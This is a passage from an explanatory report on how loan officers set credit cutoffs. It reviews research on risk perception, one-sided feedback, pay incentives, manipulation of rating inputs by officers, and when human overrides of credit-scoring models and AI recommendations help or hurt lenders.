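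People can also be too tolerant of unlikely losses outside the laboratory. *Sources of Bias in Naturalistic Decision Making Under Risk* (Qin, 2024) reports that, in experiments based on tornadoes and droughts, people often fail to protect themselves when severe weather is unlikely but protection would still be worthwhile. This is what we would expect if people started from a cutoff of 50% and didn't lower it enough. If they instead overestimated small chances, they would protect themselves too often.

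Loan officers with a calibrated forecast have an easier task than Healy and Kubovy's students, who had to learn how the heights were distributed. But they may still miss the best cutoff, even when they state one explicitly. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, asked people to set the threshold for an alert that would help them identify faulty products. Participants knew the payoffs and how common faults were, but no group chose the best threshold. They came closest when they could see how often the alert would be right at each setting.

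A lender could give its credit committee similar information, such as the expected default rates above and below each possible cutoff. At the best cutoff in the running example, 6.9% of approved applicants and 26.9% of refused applicants would default. The committee would also need the default rate of applicants right at the cutoff.

### One-sided feedback

Lenders observe repayment only on approved loans, so officers never learn which refused applicants would have repaid. This makes excessive pessimism much harder to correct than excessive optimism.

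Suppose applicants in one trade have a true PD of 10%. One officer believes it is 4% and another believes it is 16%, so their average belief is correct. The optimistic officer approves these applicants and, after enough defaults, learns that the rate is 10%. The pessimistic officer, whose cutoff is 13.8%, rejects them all and continues to believe it is 16%. Their average belief rises to 13%, even though neither misread any evidence.

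Bad luck can have the same effect. An officer who makes ten loans, each with a PD of 10%, has a 7% chance of seeing three or more defaults. If this persuades the officer to stop lending to such borrowers, no later repayments will correct the impression. An officer who sees no defaults in the first ten loans may become too confident, but will continue to lend and learn from the results.

One-sided feedback changes officers' beliefs about risk without changing how much risk they are willing to accept. A researcher who compared their approvals with a model's forecasts would still find a low revealed cutoff. A good forecast could correct an officer's pessimism, provided the officer trusted it and the lender had enough repayment records from similar applicants.

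Officers can also be blamed for a default, since the file has their name on it, but not for turning away a good borrower whom the lender never identified. That would make them stricter even if their beliefs were accurate.

No published experiment appears to have measured how one-sided feedback affects loan officers' cutoffs. Many laboratory experiments remove it by design. Nizri and colleagues showed participants the outcome of every loan, including loans the participants had rated unlikely to be approved, and Healy and Kubovy gave their students the correct answer each time. People may therefore look less strict in those experiments than they would become in a bank.

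### Fear of going against a recommendation

A recommendation can change an officer's cutoff even if it adds nothing to what the officer knows. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person for whom a mistake is worse when it goes against an algorithm's advice. The person might fear an audit or criticism, or might treat the recommended action as a reference point, so that a bad result from departing from it feels like a loss.

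In lending terms, let D be the extra cost to the officer of approving someone against a recommendation to refuse and then seeing a default. Let E be the extra cost of refusing a good applicant whom the algorithm recommended. The officer's cutoff is then

- G / (G + L + D) after a recommendation to refuse
- (G + E) / (G + E + L) after a recommendation to approve.

If D is $5,000 and E is $800, the cutoffs in the running example are 7.4% and 24.2%. The officer is too strict after a recommendation to refuse and too lenient after a recommendation to approve. In practice, one-sided feedback would keep E small, so the officer would mostly be too strict.

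The lender loses the benefit of the officer's soft information. The earlier applicant had a model PD of 20%, but a new contract lowers the applicant's PD to 11.1%, low enough to approve. If the system has recommended refusal and the officer's cutoff has fallen to 7.4%, the officer will refuse despite knowing about the contract. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some situations giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none.

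They suggest that the system make the feared recommendation less often, so that an officer with good information about a borderline applicant doesn't have to contradict it. They also suggest that the system give no recommendation when it is unsure. The yellow light at the German banks that HIIG studied resembles this second remedy, because it lets the analyst decide without overruling the system.

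Showing officers the PD instead of a recommendation may not be enough because, as McLaughlin and Spiess point out, people can read a high risk score as an implicit recommendation. Their model then supports withholding the score in borderline cases, but this also deprives the officer of useful information. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how strongly the officer fears going against a recommendation and how much the officer knows.

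The model assumes this fear and does not measure it. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Albright's 2023 study of bail decisions, which found that recommendations change how judges weigh risk. Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists often went against the AI signal, but they were taking a survey and had no supervisor to answer to. Officers might be much more reluctant at a bank that requires them to justify every override in writing.

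### Telling the causes apart

The evidence for these causes comes mostly from students, online workers and theory. Studies of loss aversion and of prompts to think about risk have included financial professionals but did not measure lending cutoffs. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested lending professionals, but at a target where several of the biases would not have shown up. The table gives the cutoffs that three of the causes would produce at different targets. The 86.2% target comes from reversing the payoffs in the running example, so that a repaid loan earns $5,000 and a default costs $800.

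| Cause | Target 13.8% | Target 50% | Target 86.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread probabilities, as in Xu and Dean's example | 2.5% | 50% | 97.5% |
| Losses count double | 7.4% | 33.3% | 75.8% |
| Cutoff moves a quarter of the way from 50% | 38.7% | 50% | 61.3% |

When the target is 50%, only loss aversion moves people's cutoff away from it, and Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists could not lose money because a wrong decision earned nothing. That they found the 50% cutoff accurately is therefore little reason to expect they would find one of 13.8%.

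An experiment with loan officers at all three targets could separate these causes, because each produces a different pattern. To test the other causes, researchers could hide the forecast from some officers to measure its effect on attention to risk, hide the outcomes of refused loans from others, and require a written explanation from anyone who departs from a recommendation. No published study appears to have done this with loan officers.

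## How pay moves the cutoff

A loan officer who reads every forecast correctly and weighs gains and losses evenly can still use the wrong cutoff for the lender, because the officer's pay may reward a different one. Some contracts also pay for refusals, which adds a third amount to the cutoff formula. An officer who earns R for approving a borrower who repays, D for approving one who defaults and N for a refusal should approve any applicant with a PD below

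(R − N) / (R − D).

If the lender pays the officer $20 for every loan made, R equals D, so no PD is high enough to give the officer a reason to refuse. If the lender instead pays $20 for each repaid loan and deducts $100 for each default, the officer's cutoff is 20/120, or 16.7%. That is close to 13.8%, the best cutoff for the lender in the running example. With 1,000 applicants, the lender would earn only about $6,000 less than its maximum profit.

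Officers on a plain salary also have a cutoff, because defaults can hurt their reputation. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) models an adviser who cares about both reputation and a bonus for success. In lending terms, suppose a repaid loan improves an officer's reputation by the equivalent of $5 and a default damages it by $100. The officer's cutoff is then 5/105, or 4.8%. A bonus of $11 per repaid loan would raise it to 13.8%, and a $20 bonus to 20%. The same bonus can therefore correct one officer's excessive caution but make another, who worries less about defaults, too lenient.

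### Penalties that officers never pay

Lenders find it easier to pay bonuses than to collect penalties. A default costs the lender in the example $5,000, and few employees could cover many losses of that size, a limit economists call limited liability. If the lender can collect only $40 of the $100 penalty, the officer's cutoff rises from 16.7% to 33.3%, and the lender loses about $138,900 on its 1,000 applicants. An officer who has already lost the whole bonus and has nothing else at stake has a financial incentive to approve everyone.

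Delay also weakens penalties, because the officer may leave before the borrower defaults. Suppose the lender pays the $20 when it makes the loan and takes back $120 if the borrower defaults. For an officer who stays, this is the same as the earlier contract. An officer with an even chance of leaving before a default expects to pay back only $60 if one occurs, so the cutoff again rises to 33.3%. This is a realistic concern in jobs with high turnover. At the British lender that Dobbie and colleagues studied, turnover among loan examiners was 62% over six months.

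If the bonus and the penalty are equally late, an impatient officer discounts both by the same proportion, so the cutoff doesn't change. But the officer has less reason to study the application carefully, because careful work pays less in today's money.

### Five contracts for Indian loan officers

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested contracts like these on 206 loan officers from Indian banks, who made more than 14,000 decisions. Each session had six real applications for small-business loans: four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had fallen at least 60 days behind, and one that the lender had refused. Officers did not know this mix, and the researchers counted the refused application as a default when calculating pay.

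The researchers assigned contracts at random and set the average payout at about one and a half times the typical officer's hourly wage. The table shows each contract's payments in rupees and the share of each type of application that officers approved.

| Pay if repaid / defaulted / refused | Implied cutoff | Repaid loans approved | Defaulted loans approved | Lender's refusals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
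| 20 / 0 / 10 | 50% | 78% | 68% | 48% |
| 50 / −100 / 0 | 33.3% | 75% | 58% | 52% |
| 20 / 20 / 0 | Approve all | 87% | 79% | 71% |
| 50 / 0 / 0 | Approve all | 85% | 80% | 64% |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | Approve all | 86% | 86% | 70% |

The first contract implies the same 50% cutoff as the pay in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment. The penalty contract lowered overall approvals from the first contract's 72% to 69%, and the 20-rupee volume bonus raised them to 84%. Officers on the volume bonus still refused 16% of applications, although each refusal cost them 20 rupees. Professional habit or concern for their reputation may explain these refusals.

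The small effect of the penalty doesn't prove that officers responded too little, because they may have thought that few applicants had a PD between 33.3% and 50%. In that case, few decisions should have changed. Cole and colleagues collected risk ratings from 0 to 100, not estimates of the PD, so their data can't show whether officers thought this.

Pay mainly changed which mistakes officers made. About 65% of decisions were correct under every contract, slightly fewer than if officers had approved every application. The shares in the table imply that, over 100 sessions, the penalty led officers to reject 12 more loans that were repaid and 10 more that defaulted. Most lenders would accept that trade. The volume bonus led officers to approve 36 more loans that were repaid, 11 more that defaulted and 23 more applications that the lender had refused. How much the bonus would have hurt the lender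 depends largely on those 23 applicants, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

The evidence on profit is less clear. After adjusting for differences between sessions, loans and officers, Cole and colleagues find that the penalty raised profit by $149 to $176 per approved loan. The unadjusted averages are much closer, at $576 with the penalty, $528 under the first contract and $555 under the volume bonus. These figures exclude applications that the lender had refused.

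The penalty also made officers work harder. In the sessions where they had to pay 3 rupees for each extra section of an application, the penalty led them to read about one more section, compared with an average of four. They had more reason to read because approving all six applications would earn them nothing under the penalty contract, as they would gain 200 rupees on the good ones and lose 200 on the others. Under the first contract, approving everything would earn them 80 rupees with no effort.

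### Pay can change the risk an officer sees

Officers also rated each applicant's risk before deciding. The ratings did not affect their pay, and a poor rating did not prevent an approval. Yet officers gave ratings up to 0.16 standard deviations more favourable under the volume bonus than under the first contract, after adjustment for officers and loans. Under the contracts that paid 50 or 100 rupees for a repaid loan and nothing otherwise, the difference reached 0.3 standard deviations. Cole and colleagues suggest that officers convinced themselves that the loans they wanted to approve were good.

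That interpretation is plausible but depends on the adjustments. In the simple averages, officers gave the most favourable ratings under the penalty contract. Officers may also have chosen ratings they did not believe in order to justify their decisions.

Either explanation makes a cutoff harder to measure. Suppose a volume bonus leads an officer to approve someone with a 20% probability of default and to report an estimate of 13%. A researcher who fits a curve to the officer's estimates will conclude that the officer has a fairly strict cutoff and misjudges risk. Better forecasts would seem to be the solution, even though the bonus caused the problem. A bank that monitors its loans through officers' ratings could make the same mistake, because its portfolio would look safer even as more of its borrowers were likely to default.

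### Testing delay and limited liability

In other sessions, Cole and colleagues delayed officers' pay by 90 days. Officers under the penalty contract bought about 1.2 more sections than those under the first contract when pay was immediate, but about 0.5 fewer when it was delayed. They still avoided loans that looked risky when their pay was delayed. These results fit the theory that delaying all payments equally reduces effort more than it changes the cutoff, although the delay also made these officers somewhat less conservative on another measure.

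To test limited liability, the researchers gave some officers 200 rupees at the start of a session and deducted any net penalty from it. This was enough to cover the worst possible result, approving both bad applications and refusing all four good ones. The payment had little effect on effort or approvals, and no detectable effect on profit.

The design may explain this result. At the approval rates in the table, an officer would earn 150 rupees in bonuses and lose 110 in penalties in an average session under the penalty contract. Officers could usually pay the penalties from their bonuses, so the limit on their losses often made no difference. The limit would matter more at a bank where one default could wipe out a year's bonus.

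### A US bank switches to volume pay

In 2005, a large US bank tested paying loan officers partly by loan volume at some of its New England branches. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) compares the results with those at branches that kept fixed salaries. The bank cut the salaries of about half its small-business loan officers by 20% and added a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of decisions. Officers were ineligible for the bonus if reviewers found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory, but it did not depend directly on defaults.

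The bank's two personnel computer systems determined which officers got the new contract. The assignment was not random, but the two groups had received similar applications and made similar decisions the year before. The data cover more than 30,000 applications and 130 officers.

The bank wanted officers to find new customers, but the number of applications barely changed. Officers instead approved a larger share of them. The number of new loans rose by 31% and the average loan grew by 15%. About 17% of loans were larger than the borrower had requested, compared with 3.5% under fixed salaries. The share of loans at least 90 days overdue within a year rose by 24%, from 4.2% to 5.2%.

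These figures give a rough estimate of how risky the marginal borrowers were. For every 100 loans the bank made under the old system, of which 4.2 defaulted, it now made 131, of which 6.8 defaulted. If the original 100 performed as before, the 31 additional loans had a default rate of about 8.4%, twice the old average. The true rate for marginal borrowers was probably lower, because larger loans also made defaults more likely among people the bank would have approved anyway.

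The lender in the running example would profit from loans with an 8.4% default rate, so that rate alone does not show that the additional loans lost money. However, it covers only the first year of five-year loans. The bank's risk managers considered the defaults too high, and the bank returned to fixed salaries in 2006.

The approved borrowers looked as good on paper as before. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers had stopped acting on unfavourable soft information. The weight of outside credit scores in approvals nearly doubled, while the weight of the officer's own risk rating fell by two thirds. One would expect this from officers paid by volume, because the bank's rules still required a respectable credit score, but rejecting an applicant who made a bad impression in an interview could only cost the officer a bonus.

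The change also made the bank worse at forecasting defaults. A model that Agarwal and Ben-David estimated from 2004 loans still predicted defaults in 2005 on loans made by officers with fixed salaries, but it lost its predictive power on loans made by officers paid by volume. It failed mainly on unusually large loans, which were rare in the 2004 data.

A change in the use of soft information could have a similar effect. Suppose applicants with a certain credit score default 8% of the time, but officers refuse the worst of them after an interview, so that only 5% of approved borrowers default. A model trained on the approved loans will forecast 5%. If officers stop refusing people after bad interviews, the forecast will be too low even though neither the model nor the applicants have changed.

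### Officers who work around the cutoff

A bank might try to solve this problem by removing officers' discretion. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies a large European bank that did so for consumer loans. A computer rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), and the bank automatically refused anyone rated worse than the cutoff. Officers couldn't override a refusal, but they entered the data and could change an entry and request a new rating.

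The loan officers' bonus, worth up to a quarter of their salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans, not on defaults. An officer earned about 20 times as much from getting an applicant past the cutoff as from raising an already acceptable applicant's rating by one grade.

In one application for €4,000, the officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900, and the system refused the loan with a rating of 12, one grade short of the cutoff. The officer then changed the entries to an income of €1,950 and debts of €10,000, which produced a passing rating of 11. The officer briefly tried debts of €19,000, which failed, then went back to €10,000 and made the loan.

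The data cover 242,011 applications from May 2008 to June 2010. In January 2009, the bank, worried about the economy, tightened the cutoff from 14 to 11 but left officers' sales targets unchanged. Before the change, officers requested an average of 2.1 ratings for applicants who first scored 14 and 3.2 for those who first scored 15. Afterwards, the jump in requests moved to the new cutoff, and officers requested an average of 1.9 ratings for applicants who first scored 11 and 2.8 for those at 12.

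Default rates suggest that officers were changing the data to get loans approved, not to correct honest mistakes. Among loans with a final rating of 11 under the new cutoff, 10.1% defaulted within a year if the officer had requested more than two ratings, compared with 7.8% of the others. Under the old cutoff, the corresponding figures for loans rated 14 were 12.2% and 7.1%. Berg and colleagues found no significant difference at ratings further from the cutoff, where officers had little to gain from changing the data. Defaults were also more common when officers made the changes quickly or lowered the applicant's recorded debts and costs, which are easier to leave out than income is to invent.

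The bank's stated cutoff was therefore stricter than its actual one. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the later version of the study, estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. It also reports that officers with low sales manipulated ratings more towards the end of the year.

### A bonus that disappears at 3%

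Making a bonus depend on defaults can also have unexpected effects. In *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior*, Behr, Drexler and colleagues studied 271 loan officers at an international bank. The bank paid each officer a monthly bonus in proportion to their lending in each of six loan categories, but cancelled the bonus for a category in any month when more than 3% of the officer's portfolio in that category, by value, was in default. The bonus could reach 150% of salary, so officers had a strong reason to keep defaults within the limit.

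The cutoff this contract implies depends on the officer's current default rate. A default costs the officer little in bonuses if the rate is near zero, but it can cost the entire bonus if the rate is 2.9%. If the rate is already well above 3%, one more default may cost nothing that month.

Officers could also stay below the limit by lending more. Suppose an officer has €200,000 in loans outstanding, of which €7,000 is in default, a rate of 3.5%. Lending another €40,000 lowers the rate to 2.9% and restores the bonus, even though the €7,000 is still unpaid. The bank counted a loan as in default only once a payment was 30 days late, so even a very risky new loan would lower the rate at first.

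Behr and colleagues compared each officer's behaviour in different categories during the same month, using data from 1996 to 2004. When an officer's default rate in a category was between 1.5% and 3%, new lending in that category roughly doubled the following month, mainly because loans were larger. Existing borrowers also became slightly less likely to fall behind, which suggests officers were pursuing late payments. Officers did not react this way once they were above the limit.

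In their main analysis, Behr and colleagues found no clear change in the share of applications that officers refused when a bonus was at risk, and loans made at those times defaulted no more often than others. An additional analysis suggested stricter screening, but they distrust its extremely large estimates. So officers seem to have protected their bonuses mostly without changing their cutoffs.

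The evidence is limited, because officers were in the range just below the limit in only about 140 of the 10,202 observations (1.4%). Behr and colleagues consider the contract effective because it increased lending without reducing loan quality. The bank still replaced it with fixed pay by the end of 2005, mainly because managers thought it undermined teamwork.

### The wrong cutoff or the wrong incentive

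An officer who approves loans up to a PD of 16.7% under the contract with a $20 bonus and a $100 penalty is doing what the contract rewards. If the lender wants a cutoff of 13.8%, it should change the contract. An officer who stops at 8% under the same contract is probably misreading risk or worrying about something other than pay, so the lender needs a different remedy. A researcher can't distinguish these cases from approvals alone and has to know what the officer is paid for.

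Dobbie and colleagues studied a British lender whose examiners earned a bonus that rose with the number of loans they made and fell with defaults in the first few months. But the lender earned most of its money later. Customers' first loans averaged about £290 at interest rates of around 600% a year, and 35% of them ended in default. Profit depended much more on whether customers topped up their loans or borrowed again than on whether they repaid the first loan.

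If examiners held one group to a stricter standard than another, marginal applicants from that group should do better after getting a loan. Marginal immigrant applicants earned the lender £570 more in long-run profit than marginal applicants born in Britain, and marginal older applicants earned it £347 more than marginal younger ones. By this measure, examiners were much too strict with immigrants and older people.

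Marginal applicants from the different groups had similar rates of early default, the measure that determined the bonus. Immigrants and older applicants were more likely to miss early payments than others who would be equally profitable in the long run, possibly because they had less cash on hand. An examiner who cared only about early default would therefore refuse more of them, even without prejudice or false beliefs about their risk.

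Dobbie and colleagues also used machine learning to predict early default and long-run profit, and compared the predictions with examiners' choices. The examiners ranked applicants much as the default model would, but not as the profit model would. This is the best evidence from an actual lender that officers can follow their incentives closely even when doing so isn't best for their employer.

Similar rates of early default among borrowers from each group who were only just approved don't establish that the examiners had exactly the right cutoff for their pay. Examiners who were too strict with every group by the same amount would also have produced similar rates. Dobbie and colleagues could not publish the details of the bonus, so readers can't calculate the cutoff it implied.

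Dobbie and colleagues estimate that the lender could have earned about 21% more per applicant by following predictions of long-run profit. Training examiners to forecast early default more accurately would not have achieved this gain and might have made the problem worse. Paying examiners for long-run profit would have been difficult because so many of them left within months. Higher profit would not necessarily have been good for borrowers either, since it came largely from repeated borrowing at very high interest rates.

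### Pay when the forecasts are better

The loans in these studies date from 1996 to 2014, and many officers now have better forecasts. The Indian results on effort probably apply least today. Many of the Indian applicants had no record of formal borrowing, so officers could learn a lot by reading further into their applications. An officer learns less from reading an application when a model has already used everything in it.

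The effect of pay on the cutoff should be more durable, because the formula applies however the officer arrives at a PD. Better forecasts might even strengthen the effect, because an officer who knows an applicant has a PD of 25% can more easily see that a loan would be bad for the lender but good for the officer's bonus.

Inderst (2009), in *Loan Origination under Soft- and Hard-Information Lending*, argues from a theoretical model that credit scoring lets lenders offer strong sales incentives without harming the approval process. Evidence from the bank that Berg and colleagues studied suggests that this works only if loan officers don't control the data. Officers there could change the debts and income on record, but had much less influence over credit bureau scores or a customer's account history. A lender that takes income and debts directly from reliable records would leave less room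 for manipulation.

A second reviewer may also help. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) found that officers inflated the ratings they proposed for small businesses when someone else had to approve them. The reviewers expected this and partly reversed the inflation. But a reviewer who marks down every rating also penalises officers who report honestly.

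Recent experiments on how people use AI forecasts provide little evidence on the effect of pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers on human decisions with AI and found that 88 described how participants were paid. At least two fifths of those mentioned only base pay, which gives participants no financial reason to prefer one cutoff to another. Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists all worked under the same contract. No one yet knows how far officers with a calibrated forecast would move their cutoffs if a new contract lowered the best cutoff for them from 50% to 16.7%.

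## What loan officers' overrides add and cost

Loan officers may depart from the lender's best cutoff because they misread probabilities, fear blame or earn sales bonuses. They may also overrule a model because it is wrong about an applicant, which is the usual argument for keeping people in the process. Whether lenders gain from overrides depends on why officers make them and how often they are right.

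### Good and bad reasons to override

Suppose 100 people apply to the lender in the running example, all with a model PD of 18%. The lender's best cutoff is 13.8%, so the model's recommendation is to refuse them all. But the 18% is an average over two equal groups, one with a true PD of 8% and the other with a true PD of 28%, and a good interview would show which group each applicant is in. The table compares three officers who override some or all of the refusals.

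| What the officer does | Loans approved | Expected defaults | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any PD up to 20% | 100 | 18 | −$24,400 |
| Finds the safer half through interviews | 50 | 4 | $16,800 |
| Approves half of them on a whim | 50 | 9 | −$12,200 |

A loan officer who accepts applicants with a probability of default of up to 20% is using a different cutoff from the lender's. An officer who interviews applicants has better information, while one who overrides on a whim only adds noise to the lending decisions.

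Officers' overrides improve on a well-set cutoff only when they reflect better information. Applying a different cutoff helps if the lender has set its own badly. If the credit committee had set the cutoff too low, at 8%, an officer who approved applicants with a 12% forecast risk of default would be correcting its mistake. Random overrides lose money on average, although the loans they produce give the lender repayment records for people it would otherwise have refused.

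To look for signs that officers have better information than the model, a lender can compare the default rate on loans they approved above the cutoff with the forecast rate. The interviewer's loans default at 8%, far below the forecast of 18%, while the other two officers' loans default at 18%. But this test works only if the forecasts are right for applicants above the cutoff, and the lender has few records to check that. If the model overstated the PDs of the whole group, even random overrides would look skilful. Because of selective labels, the test also can't assess officers who refuse applicants below the cutoff.

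### A slider for trade credit

Some of the best evidence that people can improve on a model comes from trade credit, in which suppliers let business customers pay later. Costello, Down and Mehta ran an experiment for *Machine + Man* (2019) with Credit2B, a credit information company whose advisory board included Costello. Credit2B's neural network scores each customer from 0 to 100 on how likely it is to pay on time, then uses the score to recommend a credit limit.

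In November 2018, the researchers randomly chose about half of 428 suppliers and gave them a slider that could raise or lower the recommended limit, with instructions to use it to incorporate their expertise and private information. The other suppliers saw only the score and the limit. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

Suppliers had always had some freedom to ignore the recommendations, and before the experiment their lending differed from the recommended limits by an average of 62%. Costello and colleagues therefore tested the effect of giving suppliers more discretion, rather than comparing human decisions with a machine's. After the slider appeared, departures from the recommendations grew 18% more among suppliers that had it than among those that didn't.

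Over the next two months, the share of credit that customers failed to pay on time fell by 13% more at suppliers with the slider. Their customers' debts also became less likely to go to a collection agency. A stricter cutoff can't easily explain this, because these suppliers lent as much in total as before and moved some of their credit from customers with the best scores to customers with lower ones. If they had just become more tolerant of risk, late payments should have risen. The suppliers seem to have had information about their customers that was missing from the model.

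The improvement came only from private companies without social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private companies that used social media, apparently because the model already had enough information about them.

Late payments got worse among customers that many suppliers were competing to serve. Costello and colleagues suggest that suppliers accepted more risk there to win sales, and they report that orders grew 68% more at suppliers with the slider. The size of that effect is doubtful, because total credit did not grow and the figures rely partly on customers' own projections. But the explanation is plausible, and it implies that some overrides reflected a different cutoff rather than better information. A supplier that also profits from selling the goods has a larger G than the model includes, so a looser cutoff may have been right for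 it.

Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and most late payments are much less serious than a default. Costello and colleagues also did not register their choice of customer groups in advance, although they based the groups on earlier research and checked them with a statistical method that searches for groups automatically. Suppliers may know more about their customers than most loan officers know about theirs, because suppliers deal with customers constantly and see their orders change.

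### Seeing the model's reasons

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) tested overrides on loan applications. Human evaluators worked with an algorithm in four versions of the task, which differed in whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. In all four versions, the joint decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*.

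Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the researchers varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind a recommendation. They did not prompt anyone to be sceptical, although Arizona State University, where Lu works, describes the evaluators as "encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations.

The algorithm was already very accurate, so evaluators were usually right to follow it, and the gains came from relatively few cases. Disagreeing too often made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to conflict with the reasons listed for it. For example, it might recommend refusing an applicant but list a long record of repaid loans among the main reasons. Seeing the reasons barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it helped them choose better when to disagree.

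These overrides resemble the interviewer's in the table, except that the useful information came from the model's explanation rather than from meeting the applicant. *The Power of Disagreement* reports that simply seeing applicants differently from the algorithm led loan officers to disagree with it more but did not make the joint decisions more valuable.

Lu says that working together reduced refusals of applicants who would have repaid, without significantly increasing approvals of applicants who defaulted. He attributes this to corrections in particular cases, not to a change in approval standards. The result is encouraging, but even a statistically insignificant increase in defaults can be expensive. At the lender in the running example, one additional default cancels the profit on just over six repaid loans.

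By contrast, the specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment did worse than the model alone. They did not see the reasons for its forecasts, so they could not tell sound forecasts from doubtful ones.

### Car loans assessed by people or by a machine

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a US car lender that replaced some of its underwriters' decisions with a machine's. They found that the machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

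The lender was one of the ten largest in its market and bought loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. It introduced the machine in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to the machine or a human underwriter. An earlier presentation by Jansen and colleagues (2021) covers about 2 million applications, which led to some 140,000 loans. Loans underwritten by people earned 26.4% of the amount lent, and those underwritten by the machine earned 2.7 percentage points more. The machine's loans had a default rate 1.6 points lower and an average interest rate 0.44 points higher.

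The machine was a risk equation based on past loans, not a sophisticated AI system. People used written guidelines to sort applicants into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The rates people set varied slightly more than the machine's among similar loans, which suggests some noise.

A difference in overall strictness probably doesn't explain the gap. The machine received half the applications, and the appendix to *Rise of the Machines* shows that it produced about 49% of the loans. The comparison is imperfect because the lender bid against competitors for loans, so an approval became a loan only if the bid won. But it suggests that people made about as many loans as the machine but chose worse ones or charged too little for them.

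The gap was widest for risky borrowers, those with low credit scores and high debts relative to income. Among them, the machine's loans earned 5.3 percentage points more. According to the published summary, humans and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the appendix shows the machine ahead by 2.6 points even among borrowers with high scores and low debts.

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen and colleagues conclude that people struggle to analyse complex applications. Indarte (2021) points out in a discussion of the paper that such applications may also be easier to manipulate. If so, people's poor results on them could reflect how they are paid rather than how able they are. Indarte proposes checking whether people's decisions earned them more than the machine's would have.

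Indarte would also have liked to see the characteristics of refused applicants, to confirm that the lender assigned applications at random. The data on completed loans aren't enough to check this, because people and the machine may have approved different applicants.

The underwriters in the experiment worked from their guidelines and did not start from the model's decision, so the experiment tested them as a replacement for the model, not as a check on it. Someone who does worse than a model might still catch some of its mistakes.

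### Loans just below a pricing line

For high-risk borrowers, the car lender required an exception and a higher interest rate on any loan above 125% of the car's value, so the limit on a $10,000 car was $12,500. Its human underwriters received an average of $41 per contract, according to Indarte, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. An underwriter who wanted to win more bids therefore had reason to favour loans just below 125%, because a risky borrower could still get a competitive rate on them.

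Jansen and colleagues found that people made unusually many loans there, and to riskier borrowers. These loans were 6.5 percentage points more likely to default within three years than people's other loans with ratios between 122.5% and 127.5%. The machine's loans had no such increase in defaults.

People also charged less where it helped them win. Their interest rates on similar loans were 0.17 points below the machine's for ratios between 125% and 126%, and 0.44 points below for ratios between 124% and 125%. In the 2021 version of the study, the machine's profit lead was 2.3 points for most loans near the line but 7.5 points for those just under it.

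The car underwriters don't seem to have changed the data, unlike the officers at the European bank that Berg and colleagues studied. Jansen and colleagues checked whether people had inflated the cars' values to get loans under the limit and found no sign of it. The underwriters could gain from the limit simply by choosing which loans to pursue and how low to bid.

Loan officers can override a model's risk estimate through the interest rate as well as the decision to lend, so a lender that looked only at approvals would miss much of the effect of overrides. A loan that would be profitable at the model's rate can lose money at a lower one.

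### A lender whose officers usually overrule the AI

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a lender whose loan officers add value on some loans but reduce it on many others. The company, based in Zhejiang, China, lends to small-business owners. It used human judgment until 2020, then let an AI system make every decision. It brought loan officers back in mid-2023 because a new cap on interest rates had made it harder to charge risky borrowers more, and because it wanted to reach a wider range of businesses.

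The AI system uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer makes the final decision and must write down the reasons.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. Officers also lent more than it recommended (an average of 162,000 yuan instead of 127,000) and charged less interest (14.5% instead of 18.2%).

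The researchers estimate that the officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, and that the AI's recommendations would have earned 12,109. But the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of loans, and their largest reductions were much bigger than their largest increases.

The officers' higher average profit came mainly from lending more. Profit was 8.1% of the average credit limit under their decisions and would have been 9.5% under the AI's terms. Each additional 100 yuan of credit brought in only about 3 yuan of profit. That is worthwhile for a lender with money to spare, but a lender with limited funds might do better to follow the AI. The estimates exclude the cost of employing the officers.

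The officers mostly overrode the AI to approve applicants it had rejected. The company told the researchers that officers rarely refuse someone the AI has approved. Interviews should turn up bad news as well as good, so officers who overrode the AI only because they had better information would presumably refuse more of the applicants it approved, unless they responded to bad news by approving smaller loans. This suggests that the officers also used a looser cutoff than the AI.

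A looser cutoff costs this lender little because it nearly always gets its principal back. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company may pressure a borrower by contacting their relatives and business associates. If a default cost the lender in the running example $1,000 instead of $5,000, its best cutoff would be 44%. A cutoff that is profitable under those conditions could ruin a lender that can't recover its money, and it may greatly harm the borrowers.

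### When these officers did better or worse

Chen and colleagues used the officers' written comments to identify soft information, such as a borrower's son being willing to help repay the loan. They compared the officers' contribution to profit on loans with and without each kind of information. The table converts their results into yuan per 100 yuan lent. The average across all loans was 0.21 yuan.

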